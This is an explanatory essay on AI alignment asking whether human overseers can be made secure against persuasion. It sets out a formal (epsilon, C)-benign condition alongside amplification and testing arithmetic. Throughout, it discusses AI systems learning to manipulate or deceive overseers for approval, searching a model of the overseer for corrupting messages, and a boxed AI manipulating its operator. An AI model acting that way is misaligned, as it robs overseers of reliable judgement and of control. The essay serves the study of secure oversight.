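# Can human judgement be made secure against persuasion? The (epsilon, C)-benign condition for human overseers

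## Why some AI alignment proposals depend on a trustworthy human

AI alignment is the field that aims to build AI systems that try to do what the people they serve want. A computer has no direct access to what people want, so someone has to supply that information, usually by demonstrating good behaviour or judging the system's attempts. Several alignment proposals assume this human judgement can be trusted and build everything else on it.

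Suppose developers train an AI to imitate a particular person or to earn that person's approval. If some message would make the person behave badly, the AI may behave just as badly when it receives the same message, and an AI rewarded for approval may learn to write such messages itself. The risk depends on how hard the person is to corrupt. One formal standard for this is the (ε, C)-benign condition, under which an attacker with a limited budget C has at most a small probability ε of making the person act malignly.

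An AI system's *overseer* is the person whose judgements are used to train, guide or check it. An overseer may be a contractor who picks the better of two chatbot answers, or a specialist who tests a model for dangerous behaviour before its release.

### Learning from approval

Developers usually put human judgement into a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of human writing, and at that stage it tends to reproduce whatever the collection contains, including harmful and biased speech. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls RLHF the dominant current technique for dealing with this. Workers called annotators rank several of the model's outputs, and the developers combine the rankings when more than one annotator has ranked the same output. The developers then train a second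 model, the reward model, to predict which outputs people prefer, and adjust the language model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model. Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on the preferences, but the preferences still come from people.

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to most questions, but people can often recognise a good answer when they see one. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) describes RLHF as turning that intuition into a procedure. The procedure works less well as tasks get bigger, because no single person can tell whether an AI has done a good job on a national economic policy or the security of a large computer network. Waiting several years to see how the economy turns out would give an answer, but that is far too slow for training an AI.

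### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed *iterated amplification* for tasks of this size. The human directs several copies of an AI assistant instead of judging the whole task alone, and developers train a new assistant to give the answers that the human and the copies gave together.

In one example, a planner has to say which of two designs for a transit system is better. She asks one copy of an AI assistant to compare how useful the designs are, another to compare their total cost, and a third to look for risks in each. These questions can be split further. The cost question, for instance, divides into construction and maintenance, and an assistant can estimate the construction cost by finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. The planner reads the answers and decides how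 to weigh them. No measurement settles how much extra cost a faster journey is worth, so her conclusion depends partly on her own values.

Developers then train the assistant to produce the group's answer without the intermediate steps, and the planner goes on to direct copies of the improved assistant. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the simplest version of this scheme, *imitative amplification*, as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), the procedure in which a human H answers a question with access to M.

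At the start the assistant answers at random, so the human does all the useful work. The assistant learns the simplest answers first. The human can then handle slightly harder questions by breaking them into simple ones for the assistant, which learns the harder answers in turn. At each stage the human and several copies of the assistant together do modestly better than one assistant alone, and the assistant learns from their answers, which keep improving as it does. If all goes well, Christiano and colleagues write, the final assistant approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the human.

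OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) states two assumptions that the method makes about people. A person must be able to break a piece of the task into clear smaller parts, and must be able to do very small instances without help, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The copies of the assistant need not work together efficiently, because the next assistant can still learn from ten copies that together do only a little better than one.

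Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, including finding the shortest path through a network. It learned them almost as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers, and needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked answers. But a hand-written algorithm stood in for the human throughout. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the training loop can be stable, but they did not test what happens when the human in it is fallible or persuadable.

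The absence of a real person matters more in iterated amplification than in most machine learning, because the method has no outside standard of success. When a program learns Go through a similar loop, the rules of the game determine who won. In iterated amplification, the goal is defined only by how the human splits questions and combines the answers. If somebody corrupts the human, the goal changes too, and nothing in the training procedure would detect the change.

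To save the overseer's time, the developers train a separate model to predict the overseer's decisions and use it to generate the assistant's training data. So the assistant learns mostly from an imitation of the overseer, which the developers keep updating with new records of the overseer's own choices.

### Benign, malign and corrigible

The proposals require *benign* conduct from the human as well as from the AI. Conduct is benign if it does not aim at outcomes that the people served would reject, and *malign* if it does. Suppose a city asks an estimator, human or machine, to work out the cost of a tram line. The estimator behaves benignly if it looks up prices and reports an honest figure, and malignly if it lowers the figure to steer the contract towards a favoured firm.

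An honest mistake falls under neither heading, because both describe what conduct aims at, and a mistake is a failure of knowledge or skill. For example, the estimator might rely on last year's steel prices and unintentionally give the city the wrong total. An overseer can therefore be benign and often wrong, and making people better informed is a different task from making them secure.

Deception makes it harder to distinguish error from malign conduct. An estimator who reaches a wrong total because of a forged price list has made an error. But if an argument convinces the estimator to wreck the project, the conduct is malign even if the estimator sincerely believes it is right, because the city would still reject the outcome. Messages that work by changing the estimator's idea of what the city wants are difficult to classify.

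An AI needs more than good aims to be *corrigible*. Paul Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* (2017) uses the word for an AI that helps people find out whether they built the right system and correct any mistakes, keeps them informed about its behaviour, and leaves them in effective control. A corrigible cost estimator working for a city would list the assumptions behind its total, point out that its steel prices are old, and stop work when the city tells it to. In Christiano's own example, the AI turns itself off when the overseer presses an off button, simply because that is what the overseer prefers.

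Christiano had earlier framed amplification as a way of keeping a system benign from one round to the next, but in this essay he concludes that he should have argued for keeping it corrigible. He argues that if an AI has a slightly distorted version of its overseer's values, and cooperates only because cooperation serves those distorted values, the small difference is enough to make the two adversaries. A corrigible AI with the same distortion knows that the overseer would want it corrected, so it helps to correct it. Christiano compares corrigibility to a broad basin. A system that starts anywhere inside tends to roll towards the bottom, so its designers don't have to get the starting point exactly right.

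Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that alignment is very hard, objects that a system may look corrigible while it is weaker than people, then behave in unforeseen ways once it is more intelligent. He thinks nobody should rely on corrigibility unless it is simple enough to formalise and check. Christiano replies that the principle would shape how the system reasons, rather than being a rule it might one day reconsider. But he grants that a system which learns corrigible reasoning can still fail to be reliable, and that learned corrigibility is not adequate protection against such failures. This matters for persuasion because a basin that corrects small drifts offers little help against an *attack*, meaning an input such as a message or argument that makes a person or system stop behaving benignly with high probability.

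### How weaknesses pass from the person to the machine

Imitation copies such weaknesses almost by definition. A good imitator does what the person would do, even after reading a message that would turn the person against the people they serve. The training objective does not penalize this response. An imperfect imitator might happen to lack the weakness, but developers who do not know the weakness exists cannot rely on this or check for it.

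When copies fail rarely and at random, the others can outvote or correct the one that fails. But a message that reliably corrupts one copy will corrupt every copy that reads it, so using many copies does not remove the problem. One proposed defence, meta-execution, splits a question into pieces so that no single copy sees the whole message.

Training for approval is worse than imitation in one respect, because it pushes a system towards harmful messages that an imitator would meet only by chance. Suppose one possible answer in a million would mislead an overseer into rating it above every honest answer. If she reads a hundred answers picked at random, her chance of meeting a misleading one is about one in ten thousand. If a training process searches ten million answers for the one she would rate highest, the chance that it finds a misleading one is above 99.99 per cent. These figures are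 invented, and real training does not draw answers independently, but the rarity of misleading answers still protects the overseer less the harder training searches for approval.

Christiano and colleagues describe the same danger in training an AI to maximise user satisfaction, which is easy to measure and ordinarily goes along with long-term benefit. Such an AI might keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. They treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, gives an example closer to an overseer's work, in which an AI confidently gives answers that it knows are wrong but that survive human scrutiny.

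This argument about what training would do with a human weakness assumes that such weaknesses exist and that a search can find them. An overseer with no weaknesses that the search could find would pass none on to the trained system. The system could still have faults that come from the learning process itself, and making the human more secure would not prevent those.

### Human judgement in AI training in 2026

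Leading models are no longer trained on human judgement alone. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can often tell whether an answer is right, and according to *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), training on such checks has produced substantial gains. The paper's own method is for what it calls "fuzzy" tasks, which nobody can verify easily and objectively. Training pauses at intervals to collect an expert's written comments, which are used to update a reward model that supervises the next stretch of training. In the experiments, a strong language model took the expert's place, so these results, too, concern the training procedure and do not test a human overseer.

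The laboratories' own documents show that people still take part in several stages of model development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes training towards the values in a written constitution. It also says the company pays workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Outside evaluators test versions of the model, and their findings inform the decision to launch. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material used in the later stage of training.

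Automated tests also do much of the checking, and they sometimes use simulated people even when testing persuasion. Anthropic tested whether its model could conduct influence campaigns, using a variant trained without the usual safeguards. The variant scored within the range that the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

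Shah and colleagues write that supervising a system more capable than the overseer is difficult, and gets more difficult as the gap widens. For sufficiently powerful systems, their approach therefore uses AI to help human overseers with the judging. As a second line of defence, they plan monitoring and access controls that treat the AI as an untrusted insider and limit the harm it can do if training has gone wrong. This plan relies less on the overseer than iterated amplification does, but it still depends on human judgement, because an AI that helps with oversight may itself have learned from human ratings.

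Developers have often not established how dependable those ratings are. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* points out that safety classifiers, benchmarks and adversarial testing also depend on human feedback. It cites a review of major RLHF papers, which found that most did not report in their methods sections how often annotators agreed with one another. Even high agreement would not show that the ratings are secure against persuasion, because a message that misleads one annotator may mislead the others in the same way.

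## What the (epsilon, C)-benign condition requires

Suppose a company sets ε at one in a thousand and C at a million dollars. Its overseer is (ε, C)-benign if no possible attacker who spends up to a million dollars trying to corrupt her has more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of making her act malignly.

The term "(epsilon, C)-benign" has no established definition, and the one given here is a reconstruction. It takes its form from cryptography and its content from Paul Christiano, who measures a policy's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the policy behave badly. Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* (2018) offered $10,000 for the best evidence that iterated amplification was doomed, and the long discussion that followed mentions attacks on the overseer several times without using the term.

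To decide whether his research should prevent a failure, Christiano asks whether the same problem would occur with "a secure human" in the AI's place. He does not say how secure that human would have to be, and ε and C are a way to specify this.

### The form of the definition

According to Microsoft's *Formal Guide to AIOracles* (2026), early cryptographers often relied on heuristic reasoning, and people considered an algorithm secure until somebody found an attack on it. Later cryptographers wrote formal definitions of security and proved that their systems met them. A typical proof shows that anyone who could break the system could also solve a mathematical problem that experts have long studied and believe to be hard. Its hardness remains an unproven assumption.

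Many of these definitions describe a game, and a game for an overseer H could go as follows. The rules first fix who the overseer is, what job she is doing and how messages can reach her. The attacker then prepares and sends messages until the budget runs out, and wins if the overseer acts malignly. H is (ε, C)-benign if, for every attacker A whose total cost is at most C,

Pr[H acts malignly when A attacks] ≤ ε.

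The probability covers chance on both sides, such as which message the attacker tries and whether the overseer slept well. The word "every" makes the condition demanding. An overseer who has resisted ten known manipulators may still not meet it, because an eleventh might use a method none of them thought of.

Nobody has a proof of this kind for people, because no known mathematical problem would become easy if someone worked out how to corrupt a careful overseer. Claims about human security therefore rest mainly on the failure of the attacks people have tried, roughly as claims about ciphers did before the formal definitions. A definition is still useful without a proof, because it lets two people who disagree about whether an overseer is secure find out whether they disagree about ε, C or what counts as malign.

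Wei Dai, a critic of the proposal, asked whether someone should try to prove mathematically that no solution exists. Christiano replied that a proof was unlikely to convince anyone on its own, because there is so much freedom in choosing the formal definition. That freedom would also weaken a proof that an overseer is secure.

Other formal work on alignment uses similar symbols for different quantities. Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* defines ⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agreement, in which N agents, including humans, must come within ε of agreement on M objectives, with at most a δ chance of failure. Nayebi proves that once M or N is large enough, no amount of computing power removes the overhead of reaching agreement. None of the four parameters is an attacker's budget, so the result does not measure how hard it is to corrupt one of the agents.

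### Malign acts and honest mistakes

The attacker wins the game only if the overseer acts malignly, not if the overseer makes an honest mistake. *Amplification Discussion Notes*, a summary of an online conversation between Christiano, Dai and Andreas Stuhlmüller, gives Christiano's way of telling the two apart when one process proposes designs and another evaluates them. The evaluator should know about any feature that the designing process knows is bad. If the designing process doesn't know that a feature is bad, the design isn't malign, and any harm it does is an honest mistake.

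Christiano wants evaluation that stays secure wherever the proposals come from, even a brute-force search. One alternative is to take proposals only from a safer source, such as answers a human would give. He thinks this would make malign proposals much rarer without eliminating them, and a safer human source will not always be available.

The (ε, C)-benign condition protects against overseers who turn against the people they serve, but an overseer who meets it can still be deceived. An estimator who trusts a forged price list has only made a mistake, so she can still be (ε, C)-benign even though the forger got what he wanted. Anyone who relies on a human judge therefore also needs some protection against deception.

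How much this gap matters depends on how bad honest mistakes can be. Christiano considers them much less worrying than malign behaviour, and says that none of the examples he has seen threatens human survival. A respondent in the *Notes* calls this one of the main points of disagreement, and worries that small errors might compound, or that an AI might by honest mistake build a successor with bad aims before it is clever enough to see the danger.

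"Benign" also has another technical meaning. BoMAI is a design for an AI that would work with a human operator in a sealed room and get no further reward once the operator leaves. Its designers called it benign because it would have no reason to seek influence outside the room. Dai objected that such an AI would still manipulate the operator's mind if that earned it the maximum reward, and suggested "unambitious" as a better word. An AI that is benign in BoMAI's sense could be the attacker in the game above.

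### What the budget measures

C can stand for time, money, the number of candidate messages the attacker tries, or the complexity of the message. An overseer may be secure under one of these measures and insecure under another. Somebody who would never give in during a ten-minute conversation might do so after a two-year friendship, even if the friendship cost the attacker no money.

A limit in dollars goes out of date when prices fall, but a limit on the number of candidate messages stays the same. Suppose it costs a dollar to check whether one candidate would work, so checking a hundred million costs $100 million. If the price drops to a hundredth of a cent, the same search costs $10,000, and the overseer is less secure in dollar terms without having changed.

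The attacker also needs a way to test candidate messages. Testing them on the overseer is slow, and she may notice. An attacker with access to a model that predicts her decisions, like those used in iterated amplification, could instead test millions of messages on the model and send her only the best one. An AI system in training could do the same if it had learned enough about its overseer to predict her reactions.

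The definition must also specify how the attacker can reach the overseer, because a test that sends her only text does not show what she would do if someone threatened her family. Christiano's analysis covers text conversations. He lists threats, trickery and bugs in the software that collects the judgement among the things that could make human judgement go surprisingly wrong. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) point out that laws such as the European AI Act require human oversight, while debate has largely concerned how effective it is. They examine the *attack surface* of oversight, meaning the places where an attacker could interfere with it.

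The budget C must cover repeated attempts. Suppose a single message has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting an overseer. If the attacker can send a thousand such messages, and their chances of success are independent, the probability that at least one works is about 63 per cent. An ε of one in a thousand is therefore reassuring only if it applies to everything the attacker can do with C.

Some attacks take a long time to show. A commenter on the prize imagined an attacker who slightly distorts the early assistants' picture of the world. Nothing visible happens until many rounds of training later, when the assistants "start a communist revolution". This attacker would lose if the game ended with the first conversation, so the definition needs a period long enough to include the consequences.

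### An attack may exist without being findable

There are so many possible messages that, for almost any person, at least one might corrupt them. The existence of such a message does not by itself violate the condition. One combination opens a door with a ten-digit code, but a burglar who can try a thousand of the ten billion possibilities has only a one in ten million chance of finding it. Christiano prefers to measure how hard a bad input is to find, because people will not encounter one in practice if finding it is exponentially difficult.

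C has to include the resources needed to discover a corrupting message as well as those needed to send it. Otherwise, if some message x would corrupt the overseer, a possible attacker is a person who simply sends x, which takes almost no resources. The overseer would then fail the condition for nearly every C, even if nobody knows what x is.

Cryptographers have the same difficulty with hash functions, which turn long files into short fingerprints. Two files with the same fingerprint must exist, so a program that prints such a pair must exist, even if nobody knows how to write it. The usual remedy is to fix the attacking program first and then choose the hash function at random from a large family. For people, this would mean fixing the attacker's method before choosing the overseer, so that the attacker has to spend resources learning about her in particular.

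The remedy works less well for people, because they are not designed to differ from one another in the relevant way. If many people share a weakness, an attacker can find it in one person and use it on the rest. Once somebody publishes an attack that works, the next attacker only has to copy it, so an overseer who was secure can suddenly become vulnerable even though she hasn't changed.

The prize discussion contains an argument close to the two-part condition. Eric Langlois won $3,000 for arguing that groups are harder to secure than they seem. He also relayed William Saunders's point that designers might have to accept that malicious inputs exist and hope that they "are hard to find or work with low probability". C measures how hard the inputs are to find, and ε limits how often they work.

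### Random failure and attack

Even with no attacker, a person might occasionally act malignly. Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. If so, his ε for a day's work is at least one in a million, however small C is.

*Reliability amplification* means combining agents that fail at random into a group that fails less often. Suppose three copies of an agent vote on a decision, and each fails independently 1 per cent of the time. The majority fails only when at least two copies fail together, which has a probability of

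3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03 per cent. Now suppose all three read a message that corrupts each copy 90 per cent of the time. The same formula gives

3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ ≈ 0.97.

Under the attack, the majority fails 97 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single copy. With eleven copies, the majority fails about four times in ten billion under random failure and 99.97 per cent of the time under the attack. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority is more reliable than one voter if the voters err independently and each is right more often than not, but under this attack each copy is right only one time in ten.

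An average failure rate does not show which problem a group has. One agent might fail 1 per cent of the time on every question, while another always fails on a fixed 1 per cent of questions and never on the rest. Both fail 1 per cent of the time overall. Voting among three copies reduces the first agent's failure rate to 0.03 per cent but leaves the second agent's at 1 per cent. An attacker who learns which questions the second agent fails can ask only those, raising its failure rate to 100 per cent.

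Christiano's formal version of reliability amplification treats an unreliable agent as a mixture of a benign policy, with probability 1−ε, and an adversarial one, with probability ε. The benign policy must behave benignly on every input, which rules out the attack by assumption. The aim is to build a group whose chance of being adversarial is some δ much smaller than ε.

His basic method samples three agents, has them discuss the problem and each propose an action, and then picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. The chance that two or three of the agents are adversarial is on the order of ε², which is small enough to ignore. The chance that exactly one is adversarial is about 3ε. In that case, picking one of the three proposals at random would select the bad one a third of the time, so the failure rate would still be about ε. The method improves on this only if the benign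 agents can recognise one another, or a good proposal, better than chance.

This is harder than having three computers repeat a sum, because many different answers may be acceptable. If an agent chooses at random among 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies with good answers cannot agree, voting may not reveal the bad answer. The agents also need roughly equal abilities. A malicious superintelligence could probably outmanoeuvre two friendly humans in a debate.

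Iterated amplification needs a repair like this because combining agents creates new chances to fail. If a task needs ten decisions, each with a 1 per cent chance of being malign, and one bad decision spoils the result, the task fails nearly 10 per cent of the time. Iterated amplification also needs *security amplification* against attacks, which means building a group harder to attack than any of its members. Christiano hopes to achieve this by splitting up the questions.

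### Measuring the complexity of an attack

Christiano measures the complexity of a query, meaning anything someone could ask over a text channel, by how unlikely it is to come up at random. He imagines that someone asks him to pick a query at random, and that he does so by any strategy that isn't actively evil. He might type random characters, or think of an event in his life and ask about it. About half the time, he would think of another question first and then pick a question that comes up in the course of answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces the query Q, the complexity of Q is

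k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

Complexity is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A query that comes up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits, and each additional bit halves its probability. A probability of one in a hundred million (10⁸) corresponds to about 27 bits, and one in 10³⁰ to about 100.

Christiano asks how complex the simplest attack on a human is, and treats this as equivalent to asking how many random queries it takes to find an attack. The two can differ greatly when there are many attacks. Suppose a trillion different messages would corrupt an overseer, and each has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ under µ. Each message has a complexity of about 66 bits, and finding a particular one would take around 10²⁰ draws. But together they have a probability of 10⁻⁸, so a random search would find one after about a hundred million draws.

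Christiano has a second formula for this case. If an attacker chooses queries at random from a distribution η, the complexity of η is the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) over all queries Q. Informally, it measures how many draws from µ it takes to get one draw from η. An attacker who picks evenly among the trillion messages chooses each with probability 10⁻¹². The ratio is 10⁻¹²/10⁻²⁰ = 10⁸, so the complexity is about 27 bits, which matches the hundred million draws.

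Because the formula takes the largest value, a single very rare query can determine the result. Suppose a source draws its queries from µ, but one time in a million sends a bizarre message whose probability under µ is 10⁻⁴⁰. That message alone gives the source a complexity of about 113 bits. Christiano's *ε-smooth complexity* avoids this by taking the lowest complexity of any distribution within a distance ε of the original. The distance is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of queries. If ε is one in a million, µ itself is within that distance of the source, so the source's ε-smooth complexity is zero.

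The ε in this measure is an allowance for ignoring rare queries, so it is a different quantity from the ε in (ε, C)-benign. The complexity is closer to C, since it is the amount of selection an attacker must apply to random queries to get an attack.

The measure is seriously limited as a budget because attackers don't have to draw from µ. Random typing is unlikely to produce a particular birthday, but a burglar guessing a door code will try it early. Likewise, someone who understands a person's fears or loyalties may go straight to a message that a well-meaning person would almost never write by chance. Christiano says there is "no way" that his formula is the right definition, and expects someone to find a better one.

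### How many queries would be safe

Christiano also estimates how complex the simplest attack on an unaided human might be. He assumes the human is a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher briefed on every known problem, so his figures do not apply to an ordinary annotator. He feels "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ random queries would not contain an attack, and "pretty unsafe" assuming the same for numbers like 10³⁰. He isn't sure where in between attacks would appear.

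English prose carries very roughly one bit of information per letter, so the lower figure of 27 bits corresponds to choosing a phrase of a few words, and the upper figure of 100 bits to choosing a sentence or two. A carefully composed paragraph is very unlikely to appear among 10³⁰ random draws. Most such paragraphs are harmless, but Christiano's confidence applies to very few of the messages a deliberate writer could send.

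Christiano thinks a team could test roughly the lower figure, 10⁸ queries. At one query every thirty seconds, forty hours a week, one person generates about 200,000 queries a year. Ten people generate two million, so they would need fifty years to reach 10⁸. But Christiano suspects that people who put a little effort into looking for attacks would find them ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would. If the true figure were fifty, the ten testers would finish the equivalent of 10⁸ random queries in a year. He would be surprised if they found an attack against a careful overseer, and if they did, he thinks the overseer could probably be strengthened against it.

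Iterated security amplification would have to start from that level of security and produce a secure system. Christiano believes that it can work only if the human is fairly secure to begin with, and that humans are, since other humans cannot reliably exploit a careful person. Each round would then have to multiply the difficulty of an attack. If each round made an attack ten times harder to find, 22 rounds would raise the difficulty from 10⁸ to 10³⁰ queries, whereas adding 10⁸ queries per round would take about 10²² rounds.

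### What random testing can prove

Suppose the testers draw 10⁸ queries independently from µ and none of them corrupts the overseer. If the true frequency of attacks is f, the chance of this result is (1−f)^(10⁸), or about e^(−10⁸f), which is below 5 per cent when f is above about 3 in 10⁸. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that attacks make up no more than about 3 in 10⁸ queries drawn from µ.

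That is a strong result for ordinary use, where the overseer might read a few thousand messages a year. It gives much less protection against an attacker who can check ten billion candidates on an imitation of the overseer. If one query in a billion is an attack, the attacker can expect to find ten, even though the test has a 90 per cent chance of missing every attack.

| True frequency of attacks | Chance that 10⁸ random tests find none | Attacks expected among 10¹⁰ candidates |
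|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.005% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 37% | 100 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 90% | 10 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 99% | 1 |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 99.99% | 0.01 |

The last column assumes that the attacker also draws at random from µ. An attacker who improves each message by studying the imitation's response to the previous one could do far better.

The calculation also assumes that an attack always works. If attacks succeed only one time in a hundred, they could make up 3 in every million queries and the test would be just as likely to find nothing. With software, testers could detect such attacks by repeating each query hundreds of times from the same starting state. A human overseer remembers earlier attempts and may grow suspicious or bored, so later trials don't begin from the same state as the first.

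Deliberately searching for attacks takes fewer queries but weakens the proof. If testers run two million chosen queries and count them as 10⁸ random ones, the conclusion depends on each chosen query being fifty times as likely as a random one to find an attack. If the advantage is only tenfold, the bound rises from 3 in 10⁸ to 15 in 10⁸. Testers might do worse than random sampling at finding kinds of attack they never think of.

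Christiano's shortcut also requires testers to recognise possible attacks, because he proposes to test only those. Testers are human and may have the same weaknesses as the overseer. A tester who reads an argument that would corrupt her might find it convincing and record it as harmless.

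## Arguments that humans have weaknesses they cannot see

A tester who records a corrupting argument as harmless does not notice her mistake, because the argument convinced her just as a good one would have. A *vulnerability* is any feature of a person or system that makes some attack possible. Several writers on AI alignment suspect that people in general have vulnerabilities they cannot find by introspection. If they are right, an overseer cannot establish that she is (ε, C)-benign by examining her own mind, however honest she is.

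### The argument from opacity

The argument is that much human judgement relies on learned processes that people cannot inspect, and that these processes tend to fail on inputs unlike those that shaped them. Nobody can guard against a failure that feels like sound judgement, so a person's sincere report that she is trustworthy is weak evidence that she is.

A mental process is *opaque to introspection* if the person cannot observe its workings or report them accurately. In the discussion of *Prize for probable problems*, Wei Dai gave the example of creative insight, where somebody thinks about a problem for hours or years and then a solution appears, seemingly from nowhere. Dai guessed that the brain has been building and testing ways of thinking about the problem, using search habits learned over a lifetime, typically without the person being able to observe any of this. Dai was asking whether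 iterated amplification could match human creativity, since an overseer can't split up a task if she doesn't know how she does it. She also can't check those search habits for flaws if she can't observe them. How much of the mind is hidden in this way is an empirical question, and psychologists have tested how well people know their own reasons.

The second step is easiest to see in skilled work. An experienced cost estimator may sense that the figure for a tram line is too low before she can say why. She developed that sense over decades of work on tram lines, and it may be worthless for a kind of railway that nobody has built. She might still feel it just as strongly.

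Eric Langlois, one of the prize winners, suggested that people are approximately *Turing complete*, meaning that for any computation, some sequence of inputs would probably make a person carry it out to the best of their ability. Anyone who can follow written instructions with a pencil and enough paper fits this description, but may still refuse to follow harmful ones.

An overseer persuaded by a bad argument feels that she has learned something, so she gets no warning that her judgement has failed, unlike a driver who notices that she is sleepy. Alexey Turchin, who also commented on the prize, imagined an AI that tests people's values and, in doing so, changes those values in any direction without the people noticing. Turchin compared this to Ericksonian hypnosis, which relies on indirect suggestion, but offered no evidence that anyone can control values so completely. An attack might also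 keep people from considering an idea at all, for example by making it seem that only ridiculous people hold it. They would then have no mistaken judgement to re-examine.

For the last step, suppose half the candidates for an overseer's job are secure and half are vulnerable. An interviewer asks each whether anyone could turn them against the public. Of the secure candidates, 99 per cent say no, and so do 95 per cent of the vulnerable ones, who are just as sincere. A candidate who says no then has a 51 per cent chance of being secure, up from 50. These figures are invented, but the answer is nearly useless as evidence whenever both groups give it at about the same rate.

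Another comment on the prize pointed out that totalitarian states have tried very hard to make people share their values, and to confirm that they do, but have repeatedly failed. Those states had to deal with people who hid their resentment. An overseer with an opaque vulnerability isn't hiding anything, so methods for detecting lies wouldn't reveal the vulnerability.

This is a reason to distrust self-reports, but it doesn't show that any particular overseer is vulnerable. She might know nothing about how her judgement works and still be very hard to corrupt. Other people may also notice weaknesses that she can't. A colleague might notice that she has become unusually lenient towards one contractor, and an experimenter can change one detail of a case and see whether her verdict changes.

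### Human values compared with machine learning

Dai makes a related argument by comparing people with AI systems, which have two well-known weaknesses. *Adversarial examples* are inputs designed to cause errors. Millière, in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), describes how changes to images that are too small for people to see cause radical errors in image classifiers. *Distributional shift* is a difference between the situations a system learned in and those it has to work in, as when a self-driving car trained in sunshine has to drive in snow.

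Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar problems. Nobody designed the human mind with much foresight, and at least part of it seems to consist of modules like those in machine learning. Dai used to think of human weaknesses as something like software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare cases. The comparison with machine learning led Dai to a much more pessimistic picture, in which people behave sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs and badly all around it.

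If humans have weaknesses they cannot see, even an AI that sincerely tries to help could corrupt the people it serves. It might give them power faster than they mature morally, or create something like social media but far more addictive. An AI that tries to work out what people most want would in effect be searching for adversarial examples to their values. If a user asked it for moral arguments, it might produce some that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

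AIs could also corrupt people deliberately, to benefit an owner or themselves. Dai thinks attackers have an advantage because they can easily check whether the target has adopted the intended values. A defensive AI has to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion, and it is unclear how it can do this. Cutting off all outside contact would keep manipulators out but would also end the conversations that help people's values improve.

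Dai was still making this case in November 2025, when *Problems I've tried to legibilize* listed intentional and unintentional manipulation by AI as one way that unfamiliar situations could make people unsafe. Another is power, which might corrupt people's values or reveal that they were bad all along, in which case people could be unsafe without any attack. *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, also by Dai, calls a problem illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a blind spot for many people, including key decision-makers. Dai worries that those decision-makers will deploy powerful AI after solving only the problems they can see.

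Christiano agrees that some inputs make people behave badly, and that reasoning correctly about values is much harder than manipulating them. But he has asked what the comparison with neural networks adds, because the details of the problem and the available remedies are quite different for people. For example, developers can train a neural network on millions of adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them, but they can't train a human overseer this way.

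Another alignment researcher told Dai that the analogy was weaker than it seemed. Image classifiers fail on pictures very close to the ones they learned from, whereas explicit human reasoning has worked well in environments far from those in which people evolved. This is a good reason to doubt that human judgement is as brittle as a classifier's. But the most obvious successes of human reasoning are in science and engineering, where, as Dai points out, experiments and real-world results help correct people's mistakes. Moral arguments have no check comparable to the collapse of a bridge built on a persuasive but wrong theory.

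### Whether values can be mistaken

A commenter objected that Dai's comparison makes no sense for values. A classifier that labels a bus an ostrich is wrong because the picture shows a bus. But if a person's own values are the standard, those values can't be wrong in this way. They may be inconsistent or may change, but that is a different problem.

Dai had no formal answer, but argued that some values are more arbitrary than others. A value someone learned as a child, or can justify with deep philosophical reasons, seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain. Dai thinks that answers about situations far outside a person's experience are closer to the second kind. The commenter expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations rather than rank them at random. Dai then suggested that values apply to mental models of the world rather than to the world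 directly, so a person may be unable to form any judgement about a sufficiently alien situation. In that case, the machinery that builds the models could also be open to attack. Dai suggests that many ineffective charities may exploit the part of the brain that estimates how much people are helping others.

The objection is much weaker for an overseer than for a private individual. Even if the overseer cannot be wrong about what she values, her job is to serve other people, and they can reject the results. Christiano makes a similar distinction within iterated amplification, picturing the overseer as something like a Google engineer and the end user as a visitor to Google's website. If the overseer has a weakness, the AI may never learn to help anyone properly. The user's weaknesses matter later, when a helpful AI has to work out what the user really wants. Designers can train overseers,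 but they can't replace the user with someone wiser. Christiano thinks it clear that most of the overseers' own safety problems will survive training, so designers have to use people in ways that tolerate those problems.

Someone else argued to Dai that if people can never identify the situations in which their values fail, the problem has no solution, and if they can, they are already immune. But people can identify a failure without being immune to it, because they often recognise it too late, as a former cult member who regrets joining does, or see it in others and not in themselves.

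### Gut reactions and deliberation

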